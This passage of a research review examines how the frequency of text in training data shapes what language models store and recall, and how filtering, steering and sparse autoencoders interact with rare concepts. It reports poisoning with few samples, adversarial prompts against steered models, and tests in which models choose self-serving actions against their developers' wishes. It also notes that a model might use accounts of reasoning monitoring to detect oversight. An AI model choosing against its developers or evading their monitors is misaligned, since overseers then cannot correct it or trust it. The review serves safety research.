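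The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues.

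These models had nothing else to learn, but in another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took only an eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, models trained with this junk data stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without it. Even with 300 exposures, the models trained with junk stored a third as much as the others had stored after 100.

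The loss disappeared when the other seven-eighths of the data repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people. The useful facts had the same count and share as before, so neither is enough on its own to predict whether a model learns a fact. The amount of new information in the rest of the data also matters. Marking every useful biography with a special token, like putting a website's name at the top of its pages, reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold.

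### The knapsack problem

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain how a subject's share of the training data can determine whether a model learns it at all. They compare a fully trained model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and it reaches the lowest average loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per bit.

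Suppose a model has room for four equal blocks of information. Successive blocks of knowledge about web text reduce the loss on web text by 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. A set of biographies fills exactly one block and reduces the loss on biographies by 20 units. If biographies make up a share r of the data, storing them reduces the average loss by 20r. To make room, the model has to give up the fourth web block, which raises the average loss by 2(1 − r).

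| Share of biographies | Value of the biographies | Value of the fourth web block | Best use of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.60 | 1.84 | Web text |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.80 | Biographies |

The best model stores no biographies when their share is below 1/11, or about 9.1%, and all of them when it is above. A model with room for five blocks has to give up only the fifth web block, so its threshold is about 4.8%. At a share of 8%, a slight increase in model size is therefore enough to go from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them. Longer training can't change this, because the values don't depend on how long training lasts.

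Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in real models. They trained models with 70 million parameters on a mix of web text and invented biographies of 320,000 people. The models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, recalled almost nothing at 30% but about 80% at 40%.

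With biographies making up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost nothing from them. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, a model of that size can store about 140 million bits, enough for all the biographies, which contain about 15 million. According to the theory, web text was a better use of that capacity.

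Removing some of the biographies can therefore improve recall. In a 410-million-parameter model, removing half the people while keeping biographies the same share of the training data raised recall from near zero to 37%. Each remaining person appeared twice as often, so each stored bit reduced the loss by more. In the knapsack example, halving the number of people lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 4.8%.

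The jumps are so sharp because the invented people are all equally common. In ordinary text, each fact has its own frequency and crosses the threshold separately, so performance on a whole subject may improve gradually. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to

1/M^(α+1)

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

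### Share or count?

A text's share of the training data also mattered in *Hubble*, a set of experiments by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025). They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data between 1 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models memorised the inserted text better when the dataset was smaller. With 256 copies, a passage appears about every 400 million tokens in the smaller dataset and about every 2 billion in the larger one. They also found that a model can forget text it saw early in training if the text doesn't appear again.

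*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned certain rare patterns from about the same number of documents, even though the larger models trained on far more text.

These findings are compatible if each exposure strengthens a memory and training on other text weakens it. The number of exposures then determines how much the model can learn, while their share of the training data determines how much other training happens between them. The share matters most when the model has little spare capacity or the rest of the data contains a lot of new information. When the model has plenty of capacity, the number of exposures alone can be a good predictor.

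A rough calculation suggests that OLMo-7B had enough capacity for the relations with good linear maps. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, each biography had to appear about once per 110 million tokens for the 70-million-parameter model to learn it. If the required frequency falls with model size at the rate they measured, a model 100 times larger needs only one appearance per 20 billion tokens or so. OLMo-7B's threshold of 2,000 co-occurrences corresponds to at least one per billion tokens, well above that frequency. But the extrapolation can't be exact, because OLMo-7B had learned most of the star–constellation pairs even though they appeared only about once per 95 billion tokens.

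A fact's small share of the training data is less of an obstacle to learning it when the dataset is large. Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. A fact that comes up once in every ten billion tokens would appear 1,500 times in a dataset of that size.

### Rare facts in frontier models

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy on a question depended strongly on how many training documents mentioned the relevant people or things. Results from larger models have since weakened a common explanation among researchers, that models lacked the capacity to store rare facts.

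Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. As an estimate of how often each topic appeared in the training data, they used the number of academic works about it, which ranged from fewer than 50 to millions. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

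quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The fitted constant α here is unrelated to the α in Gu and colleagues' rule. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in the number of works raised the score by about 0.08, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family.

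Smith and colleagues suggest that frequency strengthens the signal for a fact, while a larger model reduces interference from other facts, as in superposition. But a topic with more literature also has more real references to choose from, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of seeing each reference more often.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the original text leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the missing name, date or other detail. To test recall, they asked questions in different wordings and in both directions, such as asking where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig there.

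GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two of the strongest models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, using page views to estimate how common each fact was, were:

| Facts | Stored | Recalled directly, if stored |
|---|---|---|
| From the most-viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% |
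| From the least-viewed fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% |

When the model could reason before answering, the gap in recall shrank from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. Smaller models still failed to store many facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) states that the gap between common and rare knowledge persists as models grow, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that in the strongest models this gap is now mainly in recall, at least for facts on Wikipedia. A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a large model hasn't stored a rare fact, including a dangerous one. But even Wikipedia's least-viewed pages cover fairly prominent subjects, so the results may not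 extend to details that appear only in a few specialist documents.

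## What happens when the frequency is changed on purpose

The link between co-occurrence counts and good linear maps is only a correlation. Researchers can test whether frequency itself causes it by training several models that differ only in how much of one kind of text their training data contains. Most such experiments concern text that developers would rather leave out, such as abuse, weapons knowledge, hacking techniques and stories about AI systems that misbehave.

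Developers often filter toxic text out of training data so that models produce less of it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that filtering reduced toxic output but also made models worse at identifying toxic text. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, reduced these effects without eliminating them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether filtering also weakens the model's internal concept of toxicity, which developers rely on when they later try to suppress toxic output.

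### Entanglement in a toy model

Li and colleagues started with a toy model that has more features than dimensions. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that lies on the same line as another has an entanglement of 1. Three features spread evenly around a plane have 0.5 each. If one of them becomes perpendicular to the other two, its entanglement falls to 0, but the other two now lie on one line and have an entanglement of 1 each.

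The toy model was a transformer with four layers and a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training data came from three processes that cycle through the same four tokens in different orders, which gave it 12 sequences to represent as features. If 12 directions could be spread perfectly evenly in four dimensions, each would have an entanglement of

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

and Li and colleagues take this as the minimum for the average.

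They then made one of the three processes rarer than the others and trained ten models on each version of the data. When the process was very rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the other features' average of about 0.8. Even the common features were therefore far from the best possible arrangement.

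A model can retain a feature even when its entanglement is high. The toy models of superposition showed that a decoder can recover two overlapping features almost perfectly if they rarely occur together. Entanglement matters more when changing a feature, because pushing the activations along its direction also changes the features that overlap with it.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 25%, and trained two models with different random seeds at each percentage.

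To measure how the model represented toxicity, they used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and hateful statements about demographic groups, which people had labelled as toxic or not. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and tested the probes on a fifth of the texts.

The probes were more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is 0.67 to 1.18. Li and colleagues don't state the unit, but it must be percentage points, since accuracies expressed as fractions can't differ by more than 1. On average, a probe therefore classified about one more text in a hundred correctly in the 4chan model. That model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, which matters because their steering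 method acts only on the best heads.

This is a small gain for such a large change in the data. Either C4 still contains enough toxic text for a model to learn the concept, or a probe can do well on ToxiGen using cues that are common in any text. If the test treated the heads of the same few models as independent samples, the p-value also gives little information about how much the result would vary between training runs.

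### Steering the model away from toxicity

Li and colleagues next tried to make the models less toxic. They chose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations away from the toxic side while the models were writing. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, then used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. To check for side effects, they measured the models' loss on ordinary web text.

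| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering of any strength it was less toxic. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the 4chan model worked better than strong steering of the clean one and did much less damage to general ability.

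The advantage is less clear on Real Toxicity Prompts. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model reached similar toxicity at a similar loss. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model but only 0.28 in the clean one. If toxicity were less entangled with other features in the 4chan model, steering should have raised its loss less, unless the same setting steers that model more strongly.

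The benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the data. At higher shares, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered model trained only on clean data. This is probably because additional toxic text keeps strengthening the model's tendency to write such text, even when it no longer does much to improve its concept of toxicity. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the best share by experiment.

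Including 4chan text in the training data also helped with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and, unlike steering, doesn't require anyone to find a direction for toxicity. After DPO, the clean model scored 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0, and the model with 20% scored 16.0. The gap between the clean and 10% models was smaller after fine-tuning on good examples alone, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8.

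Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance.

### Other explanations for the 4chan result

The experiment changed more than the frequency of toxicity. Posts on 4chan are also short, informal and argumentative, and they often discuss the groups that ToxiGen's statements are about. Any of these differences could help a model separate toxic statements from harmless ones. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion to another model's training data would have shown how much these differences matter.

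Because the amount of C4 stayed fixed, models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens overall, up to 25.7 billion instead of 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts on a general knowledge test and found small differences, but they don't report such a comparison for the probes.

They also never measured entanglement in OLMo-1B. They inferred it from the probes and the steering, but the higher loss under strong steering is evidence against that inference. The best-supported conclusion is the practical one, that a moderate amount of toxic text made this small model easier to detoxify.

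The result may also not apply to rare concepts. Even at the lowest dose, the models saw about a billion tokens of 4chan, far more than any training set is likely to contain about a particular nerve agent. The experiment compares a common kind of text with an even more common one and covers only one concept.

### Filtering out weapons knowledge

Removing text works better when the aim is to keep a model from learning specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents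 to a small classifier to decide which to keep.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate a model's knowledge. On the original questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering didn't reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

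A low score could still mean that the model has the knowledge but fails to express it. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. For comparison, they also tested an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text. That model also scored low at first, but it soon recovered the knowledge, even when fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia articles. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of training on the dangerous subject itself.

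This is good evidence that filtering had kept most of the knowledge out of the weights. Each document appeared only twice in the fine-tuning, and language models usually need many more exposures to learn a fact from scratch. A model that already had the knowledge should have recovered it quickly, as the model with circuit breaking did.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a paper's abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. In a forum post, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for models whose weights anyone can download, and expects filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

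A more selective filter had a smaller effect in an experiment at Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a classifier judged harmful. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Performance on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model's score on the weapons questions was already close to chance, which left little room for a larger effect.

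Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that scores well on its own test may not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge. A large language model with written instructions was the best classifier at separating artificial examples of harmful and harmless documents. When they used it as a second check on flagged documents, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

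Filtering should work best on facts that were already rare in the training data, because an imperfect filter leaves fewer copies of them. If a filter removes 95% of the relevant documents, a fact that appeared in 10,000 documents remains in 500, which may be enough for a large model to learn it, while a fact that appeared in 100 remains in only five.

It is hard to tell how widely companies use such filters. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies reveal few details of how they prepare their data.

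### Why hacking skills survived in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to limit a practical skill, hacking, rather than factual knowledge. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed security-related text and exercises from the training data but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so the two can be compared directly.

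An in-house test measured how well both versions could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

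The scoring may hide part of the effect, because a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

The released model is still good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks built to test attacks.

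A model can still learn to hack when explicit examples are removed from its training data, because hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a program uses memory, write a test, run it and interpret the error. Ordinary programming requires the same skills, so a large share of the training data strengthens them. Even writing past the end of a block of memory is a common topic in harmless bug reports. Maier notes that Moonshot hadn't set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability grew as the company scaled up its general training.

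General skills can matter a lot in a hacking attack. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, of which 18 are ordinary programming and two require special knowledge of hacking. The model has to get every step right.

| Model | Success on each ordinary step | Success on each special step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 97% | 95% | 52% |
| New, unfiltered | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| New, filtered | 99% | 85% | 60% |

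Filtering makes the new model much worse at the special steps, but the model still does better than the old one because it has improved slightly at everything else. A question about a particular virus is more like a task with one special step, so being good at other things hardly helps if the model doesn't know the answer.

Moonshot's test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, which supplied some of the information the filter had removed. Information in the prompt can replace information missing from the weights, as with the abstracts in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that can run its own code can also use trial and error to discover a technique it never read about, which is much harder with a pathogen.

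Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the removal came after the original pretraining. K3.1 Pro may have started with hacking concepts it learned during that pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a model that had never seen them. Even that model might still have the skill. Anthropic, which is testing an alternative to filtering called GRAM, warns that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

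### Text about AI misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out text such as research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers. A model trained on these papers may be better at such behaviour, or more inclined towards it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

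One version had ordinary training data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage. The other two kept the ordinary data and had about 1% of extra, artificially written text, which described AI systems either behaving badly or behaving well in high-stakes situations. Tice and colleagues then presented each model with scenarios and two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own interests at the expense of its developers' wishes. The models chose that action at the following rates:

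| Training data | Scenarios covered by the artificial text | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, including on scenarios that the stories didn't cover. Stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, limited to the scenarios they covered. A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% don't indicate a strong preference either way. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and the models were too small for realistic tests in which an AI system carries out a long task.

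These results concern behaviour and show why it is a poor guide to representation. For each scenario covered, the two sets of artificial text contained about the same number of documents, roughly 2,800. The stories of good behaviour often described an AI system considering the bad option before rejecting it. Both models were therefore trained on a lot of text about possible AI misbehaviour, and both may represent it well, yet they behaved in opposite ways. How often a behaviour appears in the training data affects how well a model can represent it, but what the text says about AI systems has more influence on whether the model adopts the behaviour.

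As with the 4chan data, Tice and colleagues found that after further training to be helpful and safe, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. They suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target, as Li and colleagues had proposed for toxicity. However, adding such stories only near the end of pretraining could leave a model more misaligned even after the further training.

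### Losing the concept along with the capability

Filtering can remove a capability, but it can also weaken a concept that developers need in order to recognise and suppress bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the balance depends on whether the harm requires precise knowledge. Explaining how to modify a virus requires facts that appear in few documents, so removing those documents can work. Toxicity and a willingness to go along with harmful requests require no such facts, and a model can pick them up from almost any text. Filtering may therefore weaken the model's concept of these behaviours without preventing them.

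O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. They tested another group's models and found that those trained on text filtered for toxicity didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The hypothesis also implies that different texts about AI misbehaviour should be treated differently. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter detailed accounts of how they monitor a model's reasoning, since a model could use these to work out when someone is watching. But they would add more stories in which an AI system resists temptation.

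Filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data could still make misuse harder to detect. If someone gives a filtered model a paper about a dangerous pathogen and asks for help applying it, the model can use the paper. But it may represent only vaguely what makes the subject dangerous, so a probe that looks for dangerous requests might miss it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can have a separate, unfiltered model check requests, but nobody can force users to keep that check once the weights are public.

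One result in *Deep Ignorance* suggests this loss may be small. Circuit breaking trains a model to change its activations on dangerous text but keep them the same on harmless text, which is possible only if the model can tell the two apart. It worked on the filtered models, so they must still have represented the subject in some form. But the general vocabulary of biology may have been enough to recognise the subject, and the harmless documents in their training data would have contained that vocabulary too.

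No one appears to have measured the loss directly. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues all judged their filtered models by their answers, and none reports training probes on the activations. O'Brien and colleagues say that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a network. The experiment is feasible because O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues have released models that differ only in their training data. Researchers could train the same kinds of probe on a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, using more and more labelled examples. If the filtered model's scores eventually matched the unfiltered model's, filtering would have made the concept harder to find without removing it. If they remained lower even with the best available decoder, the filtered model would have a poorer representation of the concept.

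## Why sparse autoencoders find common concepts first

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can miss a rare concept even when the network represents it well. An SAE learns a set of directions from a sample of text, and its training favours concepts that are common in that sample. Researchers who want to know whether filtering has weakened a concept therefore need a tool without this frequency bias.

### What the loss rewards

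In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the activity of latent i for an activation vector x is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

and the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The latent reads from the direction eᵢ and writes back along the direction dᵢ, while b and cᵢ are adjustable constants. Over a large sample of tokens, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

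The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to how much it contributes, which keeps the number of active latents small. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

Suppose a rare concept is present in a share p of the tokens and adds a vector of length s to the activations each time, in a direction perpendicular to those of all other concepts. Without a latent for it, the SAE has an error of s² on each of those tokens. With a latent, the best activity is s − λ/2, slightly too low because of the penalty, and the loss on each of those tokens is λs − λ²/4. If s is greater than λ/2, the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

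p(s − λ/2)²

With λ = 0.2 and s = 1, this is 0.81p, so a latent for a concept 100 times rarer is worth a hundredth as much. A concept with a strength of only 0.1 isn't worth a latent, however common it is. Rare concepts can be at a disadvantage in both frequency and strength, because gradient descent may also have left them weak in the network.

Squared strength weights concepts in the SAE's loss as importance did in the network's own training. The two can differ greatly, because the SAE's loss doesn't depend on what the network does with its activations. Shi and colleagues describe a case that Braun and colleagues found, in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

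### Splitting common concepts

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) starts with the simplest case, where each concept is either fully present or absent and all are equally strong. The best sparse autoencoder with N latents has one latent for each of the N most common concepts. But real concepts come in varieties, so a second latent for a common concept can be more useful than the first latent for a rare one.

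Suppose dogs come up in 1% of tokens, half of them large and half small. "Dog" shifts the activations by 1 unit, and each size shifts them by a further 0.1, in opposite directions. A single dog latent leaves a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, on each of these tokens. Separate latents for large and small dogs remove this error, which lowers the average loss by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 if we ignore the small change in the sparsity penalty. A latent for a concept that shifts the activations by up to 1 unit but occurs once in a million tokens lowers the loss by at most 0.000001, which is 100 times less. Such a concept would have to occur more than once in 10,000 tokens for its latent to lower the loss more than splitting the dog latent does.

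Michaud and colleagues treat this as a general allocation problem. If concept i has frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, the best SAE minimises

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(n) is the loss that remains on concept i when it has n latents, and the nᵢ add up to N. For a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, this loss can fall gradually as more latents cover the circle in shorter arcs.

To see what this does to rare concepts, they let frequencies fall as i^−(1+α) and the loss on each concept fall as n^−β. When β is greater than α, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller, it grows only as

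N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents covers only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one of their simulations, where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs are this inefficient, because nobody has measured α or β for the features of a real network. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that dozens of latents were useful. The benefit of extra latents ran out early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as real activations may well do. But Shi and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAEs kept improving on curved features long after they had more latents than the features had dimensions.

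SAEs can also split a concept that has no varieties. Makelov and colleagues considered artificial activations that formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents. An SAE with more latents has therefore not necessarily found more concepts.

Splitting can also make a general latent miss some examples of its concept, which researchers call absorption. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. If "short" and "starts with S" each have their own latent with a strength of 1, the sparsity penalty on that word is 2λ. If the "short" latent writes both directions and the general latent stays inactive, the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is only about 1.4λ. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning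 with S but not to "short". Similarly, a latent that seems to represent deception in general could fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Which concepts have latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the latents were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

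To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the concept's name and took the five most active latents on the final token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any of these explanations was specifically about the concept. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

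In every category, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. For each SAE, a concept became more likely than not to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | One divided by live latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 1 |
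| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million | 11 |

Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live latents made the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincide. The hypothetical nerve-agent chemical from the start of this report, which appears once in ten million tokens, would have a slightly better than even chance of having a latent in the largest SAE and would probably have none in the smallest.

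The last column shows how one common concept, San Francisco, split into more latents as the SAEs grew. The smallest SAE has one latent for it, and the largest has eleven narrower ones. Live latents overall grew by about the same factor. The larger SAEs also found new concepts, such as a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest SAE, so not every concept can have split this much.

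The frequencies are approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted how often each name appeared with a space on either side in a stand-in for the SAE's training data, which overcounts elements such as lead. They also chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, so the rule may not apply to a concept like deception, which a text can describe in many ways.

### A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens

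By this rule, an SAE would need roughly a billion live latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the live latents alone would take about 8 trillion parameters.

Such an SAE would also need more data. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

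Even if a sparse autoencoder learned a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, it would be hard to tell. A latent that responds only to that concept would have a 99% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a test using a sample of that size would usually count it as dead.

### Is the SAE or the network responsible?

The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two was responsible for the missing latents. Their comparison of SAE sizes partly answers the question. All three SAEs received the same activations, so any concept with a latent only in the largest SAE was also present in the smaller ones' input. The frequency at which latents become likely also changed with the size of the SAE, while the network stayed the same. The cut-off therefore seems to come mainly from the SAE, at least down to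 about one in 12 million. It remains unclear whether the concepts missing from the largest SAE are also weaker in the network, which would make them less useful to an SAE of any size.

Board games provide a more direct check because researchers know what a network needs to represent. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network that predicts chess moves. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at reading properties of the board from the network's activations, but the best SAEs scored 0.48 when a single latent had to identify each property. The network therefore represented many properties for which the SAEs had no good latent.

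### Specialised sparse autoencoders

Another way to separate the two causes is to keep the network fixed and change the text used to train the SAE. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith did this with Gemma-2b, a small language model. They started with an ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents. They then used a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection, and trained the SAE further on that text.

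For comparison, they further trained the same SAE on the whole collection. They then checked which tokens each SAE's latents promoted most strongly in the model's output. The specialised SAE's latents covered considerably more of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them physics terms. Since both SAEs decompose the same network's activations, the difference must come from their training data.

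Retrieving texts by meaning worked better than retrieving them by shared words, especially when testing the SAE on physics text in a different format. Repeated training on the original sample improved results on similar text but worsened them on the different format, probably because the SAE learned the sample's style along with its subject.

Specialisation changes which concepts are common, but within the new data the SAE still favours the most common ones. The study therefore also tried a tilted loss:

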